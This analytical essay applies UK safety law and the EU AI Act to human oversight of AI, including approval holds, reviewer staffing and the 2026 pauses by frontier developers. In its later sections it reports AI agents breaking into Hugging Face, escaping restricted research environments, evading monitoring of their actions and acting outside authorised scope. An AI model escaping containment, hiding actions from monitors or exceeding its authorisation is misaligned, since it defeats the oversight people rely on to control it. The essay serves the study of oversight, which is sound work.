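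European standards bodies are writing a standard on human oversight to support the EU AI Act. They first planned to cover oversight in a broader document with logging and transparency, which is how the Institute for Standardization of Serbia still describes it, but later gave it a separate part. Germany's standards institute, DIN, opened the draft for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft contains both requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. DIN describes it as "not specific to any particular sector", so it has to cover uses as different as medical scans and loan applications and is unlikely to set how long a hold should be.

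Work on logging standards is further ahead. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard had reached its final draft and its European counterpart had gone out for comment. A log helps people investigate a harmful action but does not by itself stop one.

HSE may recognise European and international standards as good practice, so these documents could gain that status in Britain once they are final. For now, apart from a few binding minimums in legislation, designers have lists of factors but no figure to meet. They therefore have to compare risk and sacrifice directly, which most duty-holders with familiar hazards can avoid.

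### When a duty-holder may withdraw a control

Good practice sets the minimum at the start, but companies often want to reduce oversight later, once a system seems to be working well. ORR says that removing an existing control is usually acceptable only in three situations:

- Circumstances have changed, for example because other measures now control the risk.
- People understand the hazard differently.
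- The cost of continuing the control is clearly grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

HSE lets duty-holders relax or alter controls when circumstances change, if the new arrangements still keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In its guidance for major hazards, HSE adds that relaxation "will be exceptional". Its examples of changes that could justify this are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

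HSE allows a company that has done more than the law required to return to a standard HSE accepts as sufficient. This currently helps AI designers little, because there is no accepted standard of oversight to return to. A designer who wants to remove a voluntary hold still has to show that the risk without it is as low as reasonably practicable.

The third of ORR's conditions is harder to meet than it looks, because it concerns the cost of continuing the control. Money already spent on building a hold doesn't count, since removing the hold won't recover it. A stop button that cost £200,000 to develop and £5,000 a year to maintain might have been too expensive to require beforehand, but only the £5,000 a year counts when the designer proposes to remove it. Reviewers' wages do count, because they recur every year.

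### Replacing human approval in Claude Code

For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls those defaults "purposefully conservative" and explains that they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which classifiers (programs that sort actions into safe and dangerous) check each action before it runs. In August it made auto mode the default on several plans, though users can still choose manual approval.

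The company gave two main reasons. One was approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Some had turned off approval requests altogether, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. The other was output. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure the company tested.

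Coding agents mostly damage files and services, so the 1974 Act would seldom apply, but the regulators' conditions are still a good way to judge the change. The most relevant condition is that other measures now control the risk. In Anthropic's test, the classifiers stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. The company also cites data from real use, in which serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at first, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work, but both comparisons favour the change.

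The cost argument is weaker. Teams that adopted auto mode may have been more productive already, and counting pull requests does not measure their value. Anthropic's customers would also bear most of the lost output, so Anthropic could count only the revenue it would lose from dissatisfied users.

Even so, showing that the classifiers beat the old default is not quite enough, because HSE also expects duty-holders to consider combinations of measures. A designer should therefore consider keeping some human approval alongside the classifiers. If the two make mistakes independently, requiring approval of every action as well would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to about 90.5%, a small gain for so many interruptions. But if the designer asked people only about irreversible actions, in plain language, and they caught 60% of the dangerous ones the classifiers missed, roughly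 the rate in Yan's study, the combination would stop nearly 96% of dangerous irreversible actions with far fewer interruptions.

A faulty update to a classifier would also weaken the check for all users at once, whereas a lapse in concentration affects one user at a time. Adelard warns that testing an AI component provides evidence only about the version tested, because changes to its data or training can introduce unpredictable errors. A designer who withdraws human approval because of a classifier's test results therefore needs to repeat the tests after each update and be able to restore manual approval.

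### Shorter holds and fewer reviewers

Designers and operators can also reduce oversight by shortening a hold. Suppose the operator of the prescription system runs Option C and wants to shorten the hold. The table assumes that the £320,000 cost of slower service falls in proportion to the hold and that the duty-holder bears all of it. The figures for deaths are the unrounded results of the queueing calculation.

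| Change to the hold | Saving per year | Extra deaths per year | Value of those deaths | Ratio of saving to value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 15 minutes | £160,000 | 0.006 | £12,500 | 13 |
| 15 to 10 minutes | £53,000 | 0.008 | £16,000 | 3.4 |
| 10 to 5 minutes | £53,000 | 0.022 | £45,000 | 1.2 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator could cut the hold to 15 minutes. With a factor of 3 it could arguably go to 10 minutes, but a ratio of 3.4 does not meet ORR's requirement that the cost be *clearly* grossly disproportionate. If the £320,000 represents the value of patients' time, the operator saves nothing by shortening the hold, so it has no cost argument. It could still argue that waiting harms patients. If the 30-minute hold causes 0.02 deaths a year, a 15-minute hold is about as safe overall.

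The size of each step affects whether a reduction is allowed. Cutting the hold from 15 minutes to 5 in one step has a ratio of about 1.8, so a factor of 2 would rule it out. Making the same cut in two stages gives a ratio of 3.4 for the first stage, which a factor of 2 allows. A regulator should therefore compare each proposal with the arrangement the duty-holder originally justified, as well as with the current one.

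Assigning more AI agents to each reviewer has the same effect as employing fewer reviewers. Removing the second reviewer from Option C saves £280,000 in wages and adds about 0.05 deaths a year, valued at £100,000. The saving is 2.8 times the value of the added harm, so an operator with a factor of 3 must keep both reviewers.

A real change in circumstances could alter this. If half the patients moved to another service, one reviewer could check every remaining approval. If a new version of the system made half as many dangerous errors, the second reviewer would prevent only 0.025 deaths a year and the ratio would rise to 5.6. But to show that the error rate had fallen, the operator would need to check about 60,000 approvals, nearly four months' output, and find no dangerous errors, by the rule of thumb for audits. A few months without a death would not be enough evidence, because with two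 reviewers and a 30-minute hold even the original system would kill someone only about once in 20 years.

### New and existing systems

An existing system may also lack a control that a new one would have to include. HSE accepts that an existing plant may remain riskier than a similar new one. Adding a control later costs more, and installation may be difficult or create risks of its own. The control may also reduce risk for only a few years before the plant closes.

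Suppose a better stop control would prevent 0.05 deaths a year in a prescription system, a benefit valued at £100,000 a year. Building it into a new system costs £300,000. If the system lasts ten years, that is £30,000 a year, far less than the benefit, so the control is compulsory. Adding it to an existing system means rebuilding the software for £900,000, and the operator plans to replace that system in two years. The cost is then £450,000 a year, or 4.5 times the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator may refuse to add the control, even though the designer of a new system must include it. These figures ignore discounting, which would make little difference.

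The operator still has to consider cheaper measures. HSE mentions partial solutions and alternatives, and expects duty-holders to check whether they can upgrade whenever a relevant standard improves. In the example, the operator could hold only the high-risk medicines for review, using controls the system already has.

HSE's reasons apply to AI with some adjustments. Installation risk at a chemical plant might mean workers cutting into live pipework, while for an AI system it means that the modified software may make new errors. Adelard points out that systems that use AI need more extensive retesting after changes than conventional systems do, which adds to the cost of retrofitting.

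The argument that a system has too little life left to justify a retrofit is weaker for AI, because designers often replace the model while keeping the rest of the system. A system that has run for five years may contain a model that is three months old. If the designer is already paying to retest everything for a new model, adding the stop control at the same time costs less. A designer who keeps updating the model but always says the control is too expensive to retrofit would need to explain why it could not have been added more cheaply during one of those updates.

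## Dividing the duty between designer and operator

In the prescription example, the designer and the operator have mostly been one company. They are often separate, in which case the designer controls the hold and the cancel button while the operator controls staffing. If a dangerous approval gets through, the designer can blame the operator for employing too few people. The operator can reply that the designer sold it a system one person could not supervise.

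### Section 6 of the 1974 Act

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives safety duties to those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe when a worker is setting it up, using, cleaning or maintaining it. HSE also expects designers to consider the rest of the life cycle, including foreseeable modifications and disposal. For an AI system, that would include the weeks after an update, when the system may make new kinds of error that reviewers have not learned to spot.

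The designer must also test the article, research its risks and give customers adequate information about the conditions for using it safely. If the designer later learns of a serious risk, it must send them revised information so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty to provide the original information does not contain that phrase, so cost would not excuse leaving out of the manual how many reviewers the system needs.

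Subsection (7) limits these duties to matters within the designer's control. Subsection (10) excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. It also requires a court to consider any information the designer provided when deciding whether the design was safe enough.

Under subsection (8), a customer can take over part of the designer's duty by giving a written undertaking to take specified steps that will make the article safe. The undertaking relieves the designer only of the duty to make the design safe, and only as far as is reasonable given its terms. The designer must still do the testing and research and provide the information.

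The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* originally required an article to be safe only "when properly used". Parliament removed those words in 1987. Under the old text, a designer could have argued that a customer with too few reviewers was not using the system properly. The designer would now have to argue that the understaffing was unforeseeable.

### Whether software is an article for use at work

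Section 53 of the Act defines an article for use at work as plant designed for people to use or operate at work, or a component of such plant. "Plant" includes machinery, equipment and appliances. Software that steers a factory vehicle easily fits the definition as a component. A program that approves prescriptions on an ordinary computer fits only if software can be equipment.

The government has said that section 6 does apply. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records a question about three kinds of AI software: programs that control physical things, programs that design articles, and programs that support human decisions affecting health and safety. Baroness Buscombe answered in June 2018 that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software" and that designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers must develop their own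 tests. She did not distinguish between the three kinds, and a minister's answer does not bind a court. In a later exchange on Parallel Parliament, someone asked what tests the department had carried out on its own AI software under section 6, and the reply described none.

Online services are harder to bring under section 6, because the Act defines "supply" as sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase, and a subscription to software that runs on the designer's servers is not clearly any of these. This matters less for a designer, whose duty arises from designing the article. It is also unclear whether section 6 protects patients. The section requires the article to be safe while a person at work is using it, but does not specify for whom. Patients also take the medicine at home, some time after the pharmacy has used the system.

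If section 6 did not apply, section 3 might, since a designer that hosts the system is running a business that can put patients at risk. HSE says the Act applies "regardless of the technology being used", and plans to publish guidance on AI in 2026/27. Its design guidance accepts that some installations may not be articles for use at work. In those cases, inspectors may have no formal power to halt the design, and can only warn the duty-holder that enforcement could follow once the installation is in use. By then the operator would also be open to enforcement.

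### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems directly, so it applies whether or not software counts as equipment. For high-risk systems, Article 14(3) describes two types of oversight measure, which must be proportionate to the risk. The provider builds the first type into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, and identifies the second type for the deployer to carry out. In the prescription example, the hold and the cancel button are the first type, and the instruction to employ two reviewers is the second.

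Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer whose manager routinely reverses their cancellations lacks authority. "Support" could include enough colleagues to share the work, but the article gives no number, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures.

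Providers would find it difficult to rely on instructions alone, although Article 14(3) seems to allow this by letting them use "either one or both" types of measure. Article 9 requires them to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, with information and training as additional measures. Under Article 14(2), oversight must also aim to minimise risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the conditions of use in its instructions, running a system with one reviewer when its instructions require two probably counts as misuse. A provider that can foresee this must therefore design the oversight to allow for it.

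### The customer with one reviewer

Suppose the designer of the prescription system builds in a 30-minute hold and states in the manual that operators need two reviewers on duty at all hours. The designer hosts the system and can see from the log-ins that 30 of the 40 operators that bought it have only one reviewer on duty at a time.

One reviewer can check 66% of the approvals, and the rest take effect unchecked when the hold expires. Each of these 30 operators therefore has about 0.10 deaths a year instead of 0.05, which adds up to 1.5 extra deaths a year. The operators are probably in breach of their own duties, since a second reviewer costs only 2.8 times the value of the deaths prevented. But their failure does not remove the designer's separate duty.

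The manual provides the information that section 6 requires, and a court must take it into account when judging the design, but it would probably not be enough here. Understaffing is clearly foreseeable when the designer can see it happening, and an instruction that three-quarters of customers ignore does little to make the system safe. HSE's design guidance also relies on the principles of prevention in the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which rank dealing with risks at source near the top and giving instructions to employees last.

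For customers with one reviewer, the designer could sort the waiting approvals so that the reviewer sees the riskiest first. Suppose, as before, that a tenth of the approvals are for high-risk medicines and cause 80% of the deaths. The reviewer could check all of these and still have time for about 62% of the others. The designer could also make the system send any approval that nobody opens to the customer's own pharmacists instead of letting it take effect.

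| Arrangement | What happens to the approvals | Deaths left per year at each customer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer follows the manual (two reviewers) | Reviewers check nearly all of them | 0.05 |
| One reviewer, manual only | A third take effect unchecked | 0.10 |
| One reviewer, riskiest approvals first | A third take effect unchecked, none of them high-risk | 0.06 |
| One reviewer, unchecked approvals go to pharmacists | Pharmacists handle a third of them without the AI system | 0.03, plus deaths from the pharmacists' own errors |

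The last arrangement may not be the safest. If the pharmacists made dangerous errors as often as the AI system does and nobody checked their work, the total would again be 0.10.

Sorting prevents about 0.04 deaths a year at each understaffed customer, or 1.2 across all 30, a benefit valued at £2.4 million a year. If it cost £500,000 to develop, it would be compulsory at any disproportion factor. But a designer who assumed that every customer followed the manual would calculate almost no benefit, because two reviewers open nearly everything, whatever the order. The duty to build the feature therefore depends on the staffing level the designer assumes, and an assumption that contradicts the designer's own log-in records is hard to defend.

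Sorting also changes what the operator must do. Once the system sorts approvals, a second reviewer prevents only about 0.01 more deaths a year and costs about 12 times the value of that benefit. An operator applying a disproportion factor of 10 could then refuse to employ one. This assumes that a reviewer who is busy every minute still spots 75% of the errors. If constant work cut that to 50%, one reviewer with a sorted queue would leave about 0.11 deaths a year, and there would again be a case for a second reviewer.

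Instead of redesigning the system, a designer could ask each customer for a written undertaking to employ two reviewers. The manual is not an undertaking, because the customer promises nothing in it. A promise of "adequate staffing" would give the designer little relief, but a promise of two trained reviewers at all hours, with monthly staffing records, would give more. Subsection (8) refers to the terms of the undertaking and not to what the designer knows about the customer's conduct, so a designer might claim relief even when it can see from the log-ins that the customer is breaking its promise. That argument looks weak when the contract comes up for renewal, because the designer could hardly claim to supply the system "on the basis of" a promise it knows to be false.

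The designer may also refuse to supply a customer who will not employ enough people, since section 6 does not oblige it to sell. There is some authority that selling with knowledge of dangerous practices can create liability in negligence. The law firm A&O Shearman's commentary *AI liability* cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker sold a ship for scrap that was likely to go to Bangladesh, where shipbreaking yards had dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal held only that a duty of care was arguable. In the prescription example, the designer has other lawful choices besides refusal, because a better design can control most of the risk with one reviewer.

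### Putting the duty on whoever can act most cheaply

Second reviewers at all 30 understaffed customers would cost £8.4 million a year, while sorting the queue would cost £500,000 once. Economists who study accident law would call the designer the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money, and many of them would make that party liable. The designer can pass the cost on in its prices and has a reason to keep looking for cheaper precautions. This approach also counts everyone's costs, so a designer gains nothing by choosing a cheap design that forces its customers to hire more staff, as it could under ORR's rule that duty-holders count only their own costs.

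Designers reply that they cannot foresee every use. A pharmacy with 20,000 approvals a year, a tenth of the number in the example, would keep one reviewer busy only 15% of the time. If the designer locked the system unless two reviewers had logged in, to stop large customers from understaffing, this pharmacy would have to pay a second reviewer who had almost nothing to do. The operator knows its own workload, patients and shift patterns, and can adjust to them in ways a designer cannot.

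This is a good reason not to make designers responsible for every misuse, and section 6 reflects it by excluding unforeseeable risks and matters outside the designer's control, but it is a poor excuse when the designer can see how the system is used. A company that makes lathes may never see one again after selling it, but a designer who hosts an AI system can count the reviewers, measure how long they spend on each approval and see how many approvals nobody opens.

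The party that can act most cheaply also varies from one precaution to another. The designer can sort the queue most cheaply, but only the operator can drop the written reports that discourage reviewers from cancelling, which costs nothing. Giving the whole duty to one side would therefore miss some cheap precautions. The 1974 Act gives each side its own duty, and an operator cannot hand its duties under sections 2 and 3 to the designer by buying a well-designed system. For this to work, each side has to base its assessment on what the other actually does. Otherwise the designer could leave out sorting because operators should have two reviewers, while operators employ only one because the system should not need two.

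### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on liability

If the patient's family sues, the ordinary law of contract and negligence determines who pays. The main guide to how that law applies to AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. A group of barristers drafted it, and the final version came out in July 2026. It does not bind the courts. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that very few AI liability cases have reached court.

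The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain. A patient usually has no contract with the designer, so the family would rely on negligence. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the developer of a specialised tool for reading medical scans may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to cause harm and to be hard for radiologists to detect. Under this approach, the difficulty of human review is a reason to hold the developer responsible. A designer who knows that one reviewer will never see a third of the approvals is in a similar position.

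The operator may still have to pay compensation first. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS Trust uses another company's diagnostic tool and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The Trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to protect patients, because it cannot delegate the duty it owes them. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains that diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the Trust has taken on. After paying, the Trust would have to seek a contribution from the developer. This is stricter than the 1974 Act, under which an operator that had done everything reasonably practicable would have complied.

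An operator's failure to follow the manual also gives the designer only a limited defence in a civil claim. The Taskforce says that damages may be lower if a user failed to follow instructions or to intervene when errors first appeared, but this defence applies only where the person harmed was at fault. It could reduce what an understaffed operator recovers for its own losses, but not the compensation due to a patient, who never saw the manual.

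The Taskforce also suggests that a developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks. This appears to reward a designer who notices that customers are understaffed and does nothing. A&O Shearman thinks developers still have stronger reasons to issue updates, because withholding one makes harm more likely and could itself breach a duty of care if a court finds that the developer had one. The 1974 Act also requires designers to tell customers about newly discovered serious risks, so staying silent could be an offence.

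The argument that designers cannot see every use is strongest for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The Taskforce thinks their developers are unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. If the prescription system ran on such a model, responsibility would fall mainly on the operators and the company that turned the model into a prescription service. A&O Shearman calls companies that build on these models the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to people further down the chain without being able to recover the money from the model's developer. The Taskforce says a developer might create a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that its misuse could cause certain harms, but it expects such cases to be rare.

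When a system leaves less for the operator to do, more responsibility falls on the designer. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while acting autonomously. A designer who advertises a prescription system as needing no reviewers would therefore find it hard to blame an operator for not employing any.

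## When adequate oversight cannot be built

A designer may accept the test and still claim that no oversight would help. Some systems act faster than any reviewer can read. Others reach decisions by reasoning that nobody can follow, so giving reviewers more time does not improve their review. If no affordable pause for review, staffing level or stop control would catch the errors, the designer may argue that the law requires nothing more.

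### The impossibility excuse

The argument is that "ought implies can", so if no affordable design would make human intervention possible, the designer's duty to make it possible lapses and the system can go on sale. The test of reasonable practicability seems to support this conclusion, because a measure that removes almost no risk is grossly disproportionate at almost any price.

This reasoning excuses the designer only from measures that do not work. The general duties in the 1974 Act are to protect people from risk, and human review of a machine is one way to do that. The designer can also slow the system until reviewers can keep up, restrict it to actions that do little harm, or leave it switched off. These measures may be expensive, but they are usually possible.

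Opacity is also partly a design choice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. A designer who picks the less readable model because it performs better has helped to make oversight difficult.

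The prescription example shows how much difference a narrower system can make. Suppose the system's reasoning is so hard to follow that reviewers spot only 5% of its dangerous errors. The operator could instead have pharmacists handle some or all of the prescriptions without the AI. The table assumes that pharmacists spend ten minutes on each prescription, cost the same per hour as reviewers and make a quarter as many dangerous errors as the system. As before, high-risk medicines make up a tenth of approvals and cause 80% of the deaths.

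| Measure | Cost per year | Deaths prevented per year | Value of those deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers and a 30-minute hold | £900,000 | 0.01 | £20,000 | 45 |
| Pharmacists handle high-risk medicines | £107,000 | 0.12 | £240,000 | 0.4 |
| Pharmacists handle everything | £1,070,000 | 0.15 | £300,000 | 3.6 |

The designer can refuse the reviewers at any disproportion factor in use. But taking high-risk medicines away from the system costs less than the deaths it prevents are worth, so the designer must do it. After that, switching off the rest of the system would cost a further £960,000 to prevent 0.03 deaths. This is 16 times what preventing them is worth, so the designer could refuse.

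Narrowing works this well only because the designer knows which medicines are most dangerous. If the deaths were spread evenly across all medicines, moving a tenth of the approvals to pharmacists would prevent only 0.015 deaths a year, and the ratio would be 3.6.

Abandoning a system can also be more dangerous than deploying it. Nobody can review an automatic emergency brake's decisions in time, but a car without one may kill more people, so using the brake without human review may be the safest option.

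### Closure and the essence of the business

HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification for an intolerable risk. Even with no oversight, the prescription system's risk is well below HSE's upper limit for the public, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. If one approval in 1,000 were dangerous instead of one in 10,000, the yearly risk would be 1.2 in 10,000, above the limit. Proof that reviewers were useless would then be a reason to change or stop the system.

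Below that limit, the designer can weigh the cost of stopping against the risk. If the design does not reduce risk far enough, HSE may still reject a safety case, ask for a different design or use its powers to prevent further work. The exception for the essence of a business limits this power, so a lot depends on how the designer describes that essence. A prescription service whose essence is instant approval without people cannot survive any hold, but one whose essence is getting repeat medicines to patients can survive even a return to pharmacists. HSE expects the exception to be rare because most businesses can achieve their essence in several ways, which suggests it has the broader kind of description in mind.

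HSE takes a similar approach to components. It may have to accept a process that uses intrinsically more dangerous components if a business cannot make its essential products without them. A designer could make the same argument for an opaque AI model, but would have to show that a simpler program, whose steps a reviewer could follow, would not do the job.

The excuse is weaker still where Parliament has left out the words "reasonably practicable". In *John Summers & Sons Ld. v. Frost* (1955), the House of Lords found a company in breach of the Factories Act 1937 for not fencing a grindstone as the Act required, even though doing so would have made the grindstone unusable.

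### Latimer v AEC

The best-known case on closing a workplace is *Latimer v AEC*, which the House of Lords decided in 1953. On 31 August 1950, an exceptionally heavy rainstorm flooded the company's 15-acre works in Southall. The water mixed with an oily cooling liquid from channels in the floor and left a slippery film when it drained away. The company put 40 men on the clean-up, kept 24 volunteers working between shifts, and spread all the sawdust it had, about three tons, but could not cover the whole floor. That evening Latimer, a machine operator on the night shift, slipped on an untreated part while loading a barrel onto a trolley, and the barrel crushed his ankle.

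The trial judge found that the company had taken every reasonable step to deal with the floor. He still awarded Latimer £550 for negligence, because he thought a reasonable employer would have closed the works, or at least the dangerous part, before the night shift began. The Court of Appeal reversed him, and the House of Lords dismissed Latimer's appeal. The Lords also rejected his claim for breach of the company's statutory duty to maintain its floors, because they held that the duty did not cover a temporary film of oil.

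The Lords did not rule out a duty to close, and Lord Tucker accepted that a prudent employer might have to take this "drastic step" if the danger to employees was grave enough. But Latimer's lawyers had not pleaded that the works should have closed, and no witness had suggested it. Nobody had asked the company's witnesses about it or offered evidence of how much disruption a stoppage would have caused. According to Lord Asquith, the trial judge first raised the point during a closing speech. Lord Porter added that the court could not tell whether a partial closure had been possible.

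Lord Asquith thought the danger too small to require closing the factory, and noted that Latimer had never known anyone else to have an accident from these causes. Lord Oaksey had doubts about the result and said he would not have overturned a jury's finding that the company was negligent.

In *Edwards*, the burden of proof was on the employer, so missing evidence counted against the employer. Latimer, by contrast, had to prove negligence, and the lack of evidence about closing the factory counted against him. The 1974 Act follows *Edwards* on the burden of proof. A designer who claims that suspending an AI system was not reasonably practicable would therefore need evidence of what the suspension would have cost.

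The danger in *Latimer* was also temporary. An AI system whose errors nobody can catch remains just as dangerous until its designer changes it, so the case for stopping it is stronger than the case for closing the factory was.

### Fixed limits combined with ALARP

Weighing the cost of closure against the risk can allow a developer to keep running a system that could kill many people, if the accident is unlikely enough. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. That is 0.1 expected deaths a year, valued at £200,000. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend at most £2 million a year to remove the danger, so it could keep the system running if suspending it cost £5 million a year. HSE thinks the judgement should reflect society's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents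 that kill one each, but it has no formula for the adjustment.

A fixed upper limit would rule out some risks regardless of cost. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that many industries combine such a limit with ALARP, as HSE's three bands do. If the limit for an accident killing 1,000 people were 1 in 100,000 a year, the developer in the example would have to cut the chance tenfold before it could argue about cost, or else stop.

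Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for using such limits. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot look at an unwelcome estimate and decide that the risk is acceptable after all. Applying the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons makes spending on safety more consistent. A limit also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, which suits a technology that changes too quickly for regulators to prescribe them.

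Koessler and colleagues' main argument against relying on risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. If one assessor puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 10,000, another puts it at 1 in a million, and the limit lies in between, a company that wants to proceed has a reason to prefer the second assessor. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors each estimate one step towards a biological attack, so that nobody controls the overall estimate.

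Agreeing on a limit would be difficult too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. For AI, somebody would also have to decide whether the limit covers all of the risk or only what the new model adds. If each company could measure added risk against the models it expected its rivals to release, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

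For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits to inform their decisions but not determine them. They say companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm it will cause. The risk limits would help companies decide where to set those thresholds.

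Proposals in 2026 still centred on capabilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI published an essay on 30 November calling for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

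Perplexity may track general ability, but it does not measure the chance of harm, so these thresholds would still need a link to risk. The proposal is more useful on opacity, because OpenAI thinks the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Under such a rule, opacity would be a reason not to proceed, so a developer could not use it as an excuse for having no oversight.

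### The pauses of 2026

Two frontier developers halted some of their own work in 2026, which is evidence about whether stopping is practicable. The 1974 Act would probably not apply, because the companies are American and the known harm was to computer systems, but the British test is still useful for judging what they did.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training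 run did not restart until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

The delay was partly due to Astra, a new model that OpenAI thought might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

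Before resuming, OpenAI isolated its training environments more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. The company says the security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A company that spent £100 million on computing for its models would therefore pay about £20 million to monitor them. With a disproportion factor of 10, the monitoring would be compulsory if it prevented at least £2 million of expected harm, such as a 1 in 500 chance of a £1 billion accident.

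The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI wrote in its November essay that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but the press accounts give no figure.

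ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has made this kind of testing part of the safety cases used to decide whether training can proceed. The restart does not show that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that earlier in the year the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

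OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model it was holding back until it met the company's safety standards. OpenAI said its new requirements, which include safety cases and stronger evidence that models behave as intended, slow releases. It has since moved on to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published by OpenAI, describes that version's safeguards.

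Anthropic's halt was more selective. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, by October Anthropic had also begun to restrict its newest models' access to the open internet, about two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar policy.

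### Narrowing instead of stopping

OpenAI's lasting change was to remove live internet access from frontier training. It built an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents can still learn to browse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company now says it does not need the live internet for training or for most evaluation.

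People who knew the industry had expected isolation to be very burdensome. InfoCom reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted the safety benefit justified this for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that members of the public who told the company to just disconnect its models did not understand how training worked. But in October OpenAI announced that frontier training was running without live internet access, which suggests that the stored copy of the web met much of the need.

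Isolation matters because human review is still slow. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. The process could therefore take an hour, and an agent might take thousands of actions in that time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a newer control that stops a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. This makes models much faster to interrupt, but someone still has to decide to give the order. Until then, limits on what the model can reach protect outsiders.

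### Whether an earlier pause was reasonably practicable

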